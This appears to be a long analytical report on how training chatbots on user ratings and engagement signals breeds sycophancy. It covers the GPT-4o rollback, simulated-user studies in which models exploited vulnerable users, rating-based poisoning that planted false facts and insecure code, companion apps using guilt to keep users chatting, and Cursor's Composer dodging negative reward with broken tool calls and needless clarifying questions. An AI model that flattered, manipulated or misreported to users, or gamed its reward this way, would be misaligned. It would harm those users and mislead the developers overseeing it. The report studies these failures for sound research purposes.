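By Sunday the company had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Changing the prompt could only partly fix the problem because the update was a newly trained model, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI.

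### What made the update sycophantic?

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also mentions that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave. The April update added a further reward signal based on these ratings.

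In its longer account, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once combined. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift larger. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

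Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation. They said that teams examined the update's components after the rollback and concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. This is compatible with OpenAI's account but more definite. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

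Evidence also suggests that thumbs were not the only cause. The version that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. If OpenAI added the new thumbs reward only in April, something other than that reward had already made the model flatter people. The new reward could still explain why HH was so much worse. GG may also have learned some of its flattery from thumbs, since OpenAI had used them before in other ways.

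OpenAI's reward included complaints as well as praise, unlike Meta's. OpenAI still says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But complaints can limit flattery only if flattered users complain, and participants in Cheng's experiments tended to approve of flattery.

### Why the tests missed the problem

OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The A/B test also gave a good result, but a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well on a test that counts them, so this added little evidence that the update was better for users.

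Some people noticed problems that the metrics didn't show. OpenAI says some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

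The two accounts may be consistent if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had talked about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Both accounts agree that the company weighed favourable numbers against the testers' impressions and released the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

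Users in the test liked a model that others ridiculed a few days later, possibly because the people who complained in public were unusual. OpenAI hasn't published the thumbs ratings from the full release, so average approval may have stayed high throughout. Flattery may also be harder to recognize in private. Someone in an A/B test who is told that their idea is brilliant can't easily find out that the model says this to everyone. Once the model is released to everyone, users can compare their conversations.

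Either way, user feedback also helped end the episode. OpenAI monitored users' reactions over the weekend and by Sunday had decided to act. Users could describe the problem in written complaints, whereas the average of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could only show whether they were pleased.

### After the rollback

The restored version remained the default for months. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognizing signs of mental illness. Some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let people choose a friendlier personality. If a company has trained users to expect warmth, they may therefore give negative feedback on a correction, even one that makes the product safer.

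Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't account for crises throughout the spring and summer. Other versions, including the one OpenAI restored, are more relevant to most of the cases. The number of cases doesn't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis or made one worse. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

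### How do the cases compare?

Only Meta's heart experiment isolates the effect of training on approval. The three versions differed only in one weight, and Meta randomly assigned users to them, so the extra hearts and goodbyes must have come from that weight. But Han and colleagues measured tone and farewells, not whether the model agreed with users who were wrong. The ChatGPT update was clearly sycophantic, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Neither case proves that rewarding approval made a widely used assistant sycophantic, although that is a plausible reading of both.

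The companies' live tests caught a problem only when they measured something other than the reward. The character team trained mainly on annotators' preferences and tested engagement, so it could see that version 12 scored well on the reward model but not with users. Meta used hearts for both training and testing, and the version that kept saying goodbye won the test. OpenAI used thumbs ratings for both and released its update, HH. Testing engagement would not necessarily have exposed the sycophancy, since engagement has its own biases and HH also did well on daily return.

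The goodbyes were also easier to detect than flattery. Han and colleagues discovered them by reading responses and could then count a single word. No single word identifies flattery, because "That's a great idea" is a fair response to a great idea. To recognize it, a tester has to know whether the idea is good. This may be why OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong but didn't agree on what it was.

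The weight given to approval also matters. At a weight of 0.1, Meta gained some hearts for a small loss of helpfulness, which a company might reasonably accept in a product people use for companionship. At 0.3, the drawbacks were obvious. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller weight would have made ChatGPT more pleasant without making it sycophantic.

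## Can a small group of users skew the signal for everyone?

When most people never rate anything, a few frequent raters can supply much of the data. Suppose a group receives n responses and rates a fraction r of them, while everyone else receives m responses and rates a fraction q. The group's share of all ratings is

share = n·r / (n·r + m·q)

At Meta, users gave a heart to about one response in 1,000, so a million responses would bring in about 1,000 hearts. As an invented example, suppose 2% of users receive 20,000 of those responses and give a heart to one in 40. They would supply 500 hearts, half of the total, while everyone else gave a heart to about one response in 2,000. If the same 2% also used the assistant three times as much as other people, they would supply half the hearts by giving one for every 115 responses. Raters can be a much broader group, though. On BlenderBot 3's public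 website, 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Xu and colleagues.

A small group of users who give a large share of the ratings does harm only if it rewards something bad for its own members or for others. The model may then treat everyone the way the group likes to be treated, or it may treat only the group that way.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the founding experiment on this problem. The experiment studied "gameable" users, meaning people whose approval a model can win by harmful means. Language models played the users in four settings where the harmful response tended to earn the higher rating.

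| Setting | What the user wants | What the model did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouraged the habit |
| Booking assistance | A ticket or reservation, which a software error prevents | Claimed the booking had worked, or talked the user out of it |
| Action advice | Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Left out the risks |
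| Political questions | Agreement with a political view | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held new conversations, and the simulated users rated them from 1 to 10. The team treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both using KTO, a method designed for unpaired feedback. The next round used the newly trained model.

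Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction wanted approval for taking medicine from work and selling it, and the trained model called the plan clever. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

### Why 2% of users were enough

In those first runs, every user was gameable. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would value an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated sensibly. The model received background notes on each user, as an assistant with a memory feature might. The notes suggested that gameable users were easily persuaded or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

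Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of such users shrank.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the share of gameable users, g the extra reward for a harmful response to one of them, and l the reward lost by giving the same response to anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful response pays only when

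p·g > (1 − p)·l

If g equals l, giving the harmful response to everyone yields a net gain only when more than half the users are gameable. But if the conversation reveals who is gameable, the model can give the harmful response only to them. It then loses nothing with the other users, so the strategy yields a net gain whenever p is above zero.

Selecting only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations can also magnify a small group's influence. Suppose three of 160 conversations, about 2%, are with gameable users, and all three get very high ratings. If the top sixteenth, or ten conversations, become the positive examples, those three would make up 30% of them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from real users may have a similar effect if people mostly give it after unusually good or bad responses.

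The model could single out gameable users even when the notes didn't describe anyone's character. In one variation, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users faster than before. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their later replies. When half the users were gameable, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of conversations with the rest.

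### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent this by adding standard safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little. A likely reason is that the model learned good behaviour in general from the examples, but also learned an exception for certain users from the ratings.

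They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the discarded conversations as negative examples, but none worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. That is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the customer would eventually discover.

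The filter failed for two reasons. In booking assistance and action advice, the judge often missed subtle manipulation. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the obvious harm, but borderline conversations got through, and training on those was enough to make the model consistently harmful. In both cases, training reinforced the kinds of harm that passed the filter.

The safety examples also improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Even without them, the trained models often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as before training. With 2% gameable users, the scores did not differ at all, because general test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. When a model reasoned in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user,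 so reading its reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either.

### Does the result hold for other models?

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with these users than with the rest.

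Selective harm appeared again, but its link with model size depended on the setting. Larger models targeted gameable users less in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84) but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk, and traced the difference to two features. Larger models responded more cautiously when the prompt cast them as a therapist and openly described the user as vulnerable. But they were also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking writing style.

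Safety training gave some protection. In therapy talk, two models without it exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did, while safety-trained models of the same size as those two did so little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model write several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the others. If safety training makes a harmful response very unlikely, the model seldom writes one and is seldom rewarded for it. The original experiment picked the highest-rated conversations from a large pool, which gave rare harmful responses a better chance of entering the training data.

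Models could earn high ratings without encouraging the harmful behaviour, and some larger ones did. In therapy talk and action advice, responses that asked the user a question also tended to score higher. All 11 models are much smaller than today's leading assistants, so it isn't clear which way the effect of size would go for those.

### What happens when the model can't tell users apart?

Many users never reveal that they want validation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied this case in a system that trains a chatbot to be empathetic by rewarding it for improving simulated users' moods. By default, about a quarter of these users (24.6%) are validation-seekers, who secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they weren't at fault. The team varied this share from 0% to 50% and tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng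 and colleagues also used. Half of the posts were by people the forum had judged to be at fault.

Before training, the model sided with 34% of the people at fault, without naming anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged. The figure rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the users, depending on which language model judged the responses.

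The model sided more often both with posters who were at fault and with those who were not, and the gap between the groups didn't shrink. It still distinguished between them, but it had in effect lowered its standard for agreeing with anyone. Explicitly asking to be told if they were wrong gave people little protection. Among posters at fault, the model's support rose by 11 points for those who asked and by 13 for those who didn't.

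This happened even where validation-seekers were a minority, which the inequality above allows if other users barely object to being validated. If l is a tenth of g, for example, validation produces a net gain once validation-seekers exceed about 9% of users. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model seldom challenged anyone during training, so users who might have preferred a challenge had few chances to reward one.

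When the team told the model what each user wanted, it learned to target validation-seekers instead. It took their side at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other people who were at fault less often than before training. Hiding information about users may therefore prevent targeting but increase validation for everyone.

### How far do the results apply to real people?

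The simulated users rewarded harmful responses because researchers had instructed them to or had given them preferences that made it likely. The experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but they can't show how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details of the experiments are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They didn't test real users because repeated deployments would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically questionable.

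Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, which could weaken the effect. But every simulated conversation received a score, whereas real users choose when to rate, so a group that makes up 2% of users could supply half of the ratings, as in the earlier calculation. If the trend Zhang and colleagues found applied to shares of ratings, such a group would raise the model's support for people at fault by roughly 15 to 22 percentage points. This is only a rough indication, because real reactions are messier than simulated ones.

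Some evidence from outside these simulations suggests that the conditions for such targeting exist. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval of potentially harmful conversations on Claude.ai, although that doesn't show that Claude targets anyone. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether assistants use customers' weaknesses against them, without any training on feedback. They gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve used the customer's distress or money troubles as an argument for the company's choice. Only GPT-6.1 Sol rarely followed such goals, promoting the company's choice in at most 2.1% of its replies.

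These models already had a goal in their instructions, so the study doesn't test whether user ratings would give them one. It does show that many models can exploit a weakness that someone mentions in passing. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective made people far more likely to choose the worse option, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. People may therefore not give manipulative models low ratings, even when the manipulation harms them.

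### Deliberate votes

The simulated users above rated responses by how much they liked them, but someone could also use the buttons to deliberately change what a model tells other people. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this on small open models by simulating a user who could only write prompts and rate the responses.

In one test, these ratings made up 10% of 2,000 training examples and promoted a false claim about an imaginary animal. After training, the model picked the false answer to multiple-choice questions about the animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. Its general test scores hardly changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem.

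The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they do little to offset a consistent push. If that is right, a company can't rely on a growing user base to dilute an attack. Sincere ratings could have a similar effect on a subject that few people ask about.

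The attack was weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts mostly didn't appear in those answers, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated the false facts only 16% of the time. Code was more vulnerable. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions. A second training method gave much smaller effects. Companies may also filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't test, so the study shows a weakness in the training methods but not that anyone could do this to a major assistant.

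### Meta's search for unreliable raters

Meta researchers Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied bad-faith feedback in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They simulated groups of honest "helpers" and "trolls" who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels misclassified 31% of new messages. Removing suspicious-looking labels cut this to 19%, and also removing users with a suspicious overall record cut it to 12%. Perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong would have cut it to 8%.

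No method worked against trolls who wrote only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. Because nobody supplied correct labels for similar messages, the filters had nothing reliable to compare them with, and most of the filters made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues also warn that trolls behave differently from one deployment to another, so a filter that works on one product may fail on the next.

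Among BlenderBot 3's real users, removing unreliable raters raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%, according to Xu and colleagues. About 30% of the people who chatted with the bot were hostile or tried to trip it up, but they used the feedback buttons less than other users did. They gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of responses, compared with 2.6% in ordinary conversations, and a thumbs-down to about 1.6%, compared with 2.4%. Much of their feedback appeared to be sincere.

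In the same data, crowdworkers judged 82.5% of unrated responses to be good, compared with 89.7% of responses with a thumbs-up, 53.2% of those that users had marked as nonsensical, and 38.4% of those marked as off topic. A complaint therefore changed the odds that a response was good much more than praise did, even though crowdworkers disagreed with many complaints. Agreement varied between samples. In an earlier check by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of likes and 79% of dislikes.

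*Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) points out that comparing each rater with the crowd also fails when a coordinated group outnumbers everyone else, because its members then look reliable and the honest raters look like trolls. This kind of filter can also remove sincere people whose standards differ from the majority's.

### Groups that complain more

Some groups may give negative feedback more readily than others. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 responses from an assistant satisfy users in each of two language groups. The first group gives a thumbs-up to 2% of the responses they like and a thumbs-down to 2% of those they don't. The second gives a thumbs-up to 1% of the responses they like and a thumbs-down to 4% of those they don't. For every 1,000 responses, the first group gives 16 thumbs-up and 4 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%. The second gives 8 of each, an approval rate of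 50%. A company that compared the two rates would wrongly conclude that its assistant was much worse in the second language.

Training on the pooled ratings could then make the assistant worse for that second group. If a reward model learns that responses in a certain language tend to get complaints, it may score them lower regardless of quality. As with the popular topics in Meta's character chats, this matters little when training only compares responses in the same language, but it matters more when training directly makes every response that got a thumbs-down less likely.

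There is little direct evidence on how such habits differ. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzes votes from a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Users chose that option in 17.2% of votes on English prompts and 18.6% of votes on Chinese prompts. This small gap may reflect weaker answers in Chinese or different kinds of request. The language of a prompt is also a poor guide to the voter's culture.

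For the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month on English prompts and 2.4 on Chinese ones. One month's rise in English was as large as the gap in that share between the two languages. A company that compares this year's complaints with last year's could mistake rising expectations for a worse model. If expectations rise faster in some languages than in others, the comparison between groups will also shift.

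## Do retention and other measures of behaviour avoid the bias?

Companies can observe behaviour, such as replying or coming back the next day, for every user, including the large majority who never rate a response. Behavioural measures should therefore depend less than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on which users like giving feedback.

Covering more responses still doesn't reveal errors that users miss. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, 22% of the thumbs-up went to responses with a subtle error. If the company instead counted every response as good unless the user objected, and users objected only to the plainly bad ones, it would have 90,000 positive examples, but 22% of them would still contain a subtle error.

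Behaviour is also ambiguous in ways that a thumbs-up isn't. People continue a chat because they are enjoying it, are annoyed, or still don't have an answer.

### Rewarding longer chats

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments at Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and a reward model picked one. The team trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep chatting, another to predict whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

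| What the reward model predicted | Change in average chat length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Chat length was a poor guide to retention. The second reward model barely lengthened chats, but it raised retention about twice as much as the first did. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

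Asking for a new reply is a kind of complaint, so avoiding complaints seems to have improved retention more than prolonging chats did. Chai's star ratings are consistent with this. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened chats by 9.8%, compared with 1.2% for one that predicted whether it would get four. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking out the best ones. Their chatbot was small even for 2023, and the paper leaves some results blank, so its figures warrant some caution.

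A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), concedes that retention may not match what a developer cares about. It therefore also measures the average time each user spends on the app, which has the same weakness as chat length.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues studied how such rewards change what a chatbot writes. They used 3.1 million of BlenderBot 3's messages, and users' replies to them, to train models that predicted different reactions. A chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and one of these models picked the best. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled replies that were controversial or unfriendly.

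| Reaction the model tried to bring about | Lead over the original chatbot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. Selecting for any reply from users made the chatbot more provocative and no better liked. Crowdworkers saw the biggest improvement from selecting for long user replies, though this also made the chatbot less friendly. People write at length both when a topic interests them and when they are angry, and a word count doesn't show which.

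Selecting for joy halved the controversial replies. However, Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as a user's anger about an injustice. A reward for joy could also encourage flattery, though they didn't test this. Still, two of the three signals produced replies that people preferred, without paid ratings, so behaviour carries useful information.

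### When the user says goodbye

A reward for chat length penalizes goodbyes. A farewell is usually the last message in a chat, and the simplest version of Chai's method labelled the last reply in every chat as a failure. At Meta, by contrast, training on users' heart reactions made the model say goodbye too often.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Across five commercial apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user there. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others claimed to need the user or hinted at something they still wanted to share. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on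 wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used such appeals.

The audit can't show where the habit came from. The companies may have written it into the characters' instructions, or the models may have learned it from users' behaviour or from romantic fiction. Chai has published its experiments with rewarding longer chats, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, so training on engagement is not an obvious explanation for the differences between apps.

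In an experiment with 1,161 people, participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals. All five appeals kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye did. After the neutral goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

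People stayed for reasons other than greater enjoyment. In a second experiment, half of the 1,160 participants received the same hook, which raised curiosity but not enjoyment. After a 15-minute chat, enjoyment averaged about 57 out of 100 with or without the hook, while curiosity was 68 with it and 52 without. The team also read 250 chats from the first experiment that had continued after an appeal. In about three-quarters of them, the participant had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. A company that measured success by the number of messages would have counted all these continued chats as successes.

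Retention might detect some of these tactics. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, but 70 when the companion begged the user to stay and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. After the hook it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, although people found the hook more manipulative. A company that trained for retention would therefore have a reason to drop the possessive replies but not the hook, which prolonged chats the most. These ratings are stated intentions about an imaginary app, and people who met the same hook every evening might tire of it.

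### Using more than one would choose

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain how people can use a product more while getting less from it. The model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos, and it assumes that the platform is trying to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay.

Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's judgement as what the user really wants. An item is worth v̄ on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it and each costs W. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user automatically goes on to the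 next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". For people who use the platform at all, the average number of items per visit and the average net benefit are

items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − p·W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the extra ones. If v̄ is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0, the user looks at five items and gains 5. The platform can lengthen visits either by making the content interesting for longer, which raises q, or by making it harder to stop, which raises p.

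| Items per visit | Benefit if the platform raises q | Benefit if the platform raises p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees only the left-hand column can't tell which of the other two applies. If it raises p any further, the user is better off not visiting and quits. The platform sees use rise steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, with no warning in the length of visits.

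In this model, retention detects the harm only when visits no longer benefit the user on average. A user's return shows that the average benefit is above zero, but not whether it is 9 or 1. Even this is true only if users judge that benefit correctly, and people who hold a false belief they got from a chatbot probably overestimate it.

The model treats W as fixed, but a chatbot might change it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with a flattering chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If the value of the user's other activities in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, the person on the verge of quitting at ten items would gain 2 from each visit and keep coming back, so retention would improve because the rest of the user's life had got worse. The measured effect was small, so this is only a possibility.

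According to Kleinberg and colleagues, use and benefit can rise together for a while if content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, as might happen with a language tutor who makes lessons fun. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often the two diverge. It also assumes that the user's reflective side is always right, but someone who stays up late talking to an AI companion might not agree that the time was wasted.

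### One outcome for hundreds of responses

Retention data contain little information about which responses were good. Suppose 10,000 users each receive 100 responses in a month. The company has a million responses but only 10,000 outcomes, since each user either came back or didn't. If it labels every response with its user's outcome, the best and worst responses given to the same person get the same label.

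An A/B test avoids this by comparing whole versions of a model, but it doesn't show which responses made the difference, and it is slow. To measure retention on day 30, a company must keep each group on the same version for 30 days, which Irvine and colleagues describe as difficult and expensive. With 10,000 users in each group and about 30% still active at the end, a difference of less than roughly 1.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

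Training a model to predict distant outcomes is also hard. Meta's researchers had much more trouble forecasting retention than hearts. Pang and colleagues tried to predict how many more messages a user would send in the rest of a chat, but couldn't train a model that did it well enough, so they used only the user's next message.

People also stay or leave for reasons unrelated to the text. When Chai deliberately delayed each reply by one second, chats became 3% shorter. A two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A company that releases a faster model with a new writing style could easily attribute longer chats to the style when the speed caused them.

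Users who leave don't say whether they solved their problem, ran out of money or switched to a rival after one bad answer. Chai's label for chat length counts all of these as failures of the last reply, even if that reply was what the user needed. This may be tolerable for a companion app, but for an assistant that answers practical questions, a short chat is often the best result.

People who leave stop contributing data. Suppose 20% of users dislike flattery, and each month half of those still in this group quit, compared with a tenth of the other remaining users. If nobody new joins, people who dislike flattery make up about 4% of users after three months. Behavioural data from that month would cover every remaining user but still make flattery look more popular than it was among the original users.

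### Accepted and rejected code

Code suggestions avoid many of these problems because the user accepts or rejects each one within moments. Jackson and colleagues explain how Cursor trains its Tab model on these decisions, using a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

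0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it (p − 0.25 > 0). The model doesn't have to calculate p explicitly, because training favours showing suggestions above that threshold and showing nothing below it.

Without a penalty for rejection, a suggestion would earn 0.75p on average, which is never below zero, so training would give the model no incentive to withhold it. A penalty of 0.75 would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor decides how often Tab interrupts people by choosing how much a rejection counts against an acceptance. Its actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

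The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the gain came almost entirely from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

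Training on whether programmers accept or reject code suggestions is a good use of behaviour, because the signal covers every suggestion shown and programmers know better than any annotator what they were about to type. But they decide within moments, so a suggestion with a subtle bug can still receive the full reward.

### How Composer escaped negative feedback

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, handles larger jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests whether it has got worse. If the model passes, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

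In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no margins of error. The agent also responded 10.3% faster, which may have improved users' mood regardless of the quality of the code.

Live training is only one part of how Cursor builds these models. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor did the main reinforcement learning for the next version on coding tasks in simulated sessions.

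During live training, Composer developed two ways of avoiding negative feedback. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and never received a negative reward on those tasks.

The arithmetic resembles Tab's. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a hard task. A real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an example discarded for a broken call counts as 0. Training makes broken calls more likely even without rewarding them, because making failed attempts less likely makes everything else the model might do on that task more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

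Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a response without an edit couldn't lose that part. Such questions are often useful, and Cursor wants the agent to ask them when a request is unclear. But the reward never made another question worse than a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

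A model can therefore avoid negative feedback by producing nothing that can be judged. A chat assistant might do this by giving advice too vague to be wrong. Feedback can also push a model the other way, towards answering too soon. At Meta, models trained on thumbs ratings asked too few clarifying questions, because the later answer got the credit instead of the question.

Showing nothing is often the right choice for Tab, so penalizing every empty response wouldn't solve this. A developer has to decide how to reward each way of not answering, and will probably overlook some. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar decision about outputs that exceed the maximum length. Some developers leave these out of training, and one team found that doing so made outputs grow too quickly. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving them out, so it kept them in.

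### Do real users expose such tricks faster?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt becomes "a bug report".

This is plausible for tricks that get in the user's way. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a third question instead will notice immediately. But Cursor says it found the drop in edits through its own monitoring, and it doesn't say that user complaints revealed either trick. Its argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is the point in doubt.

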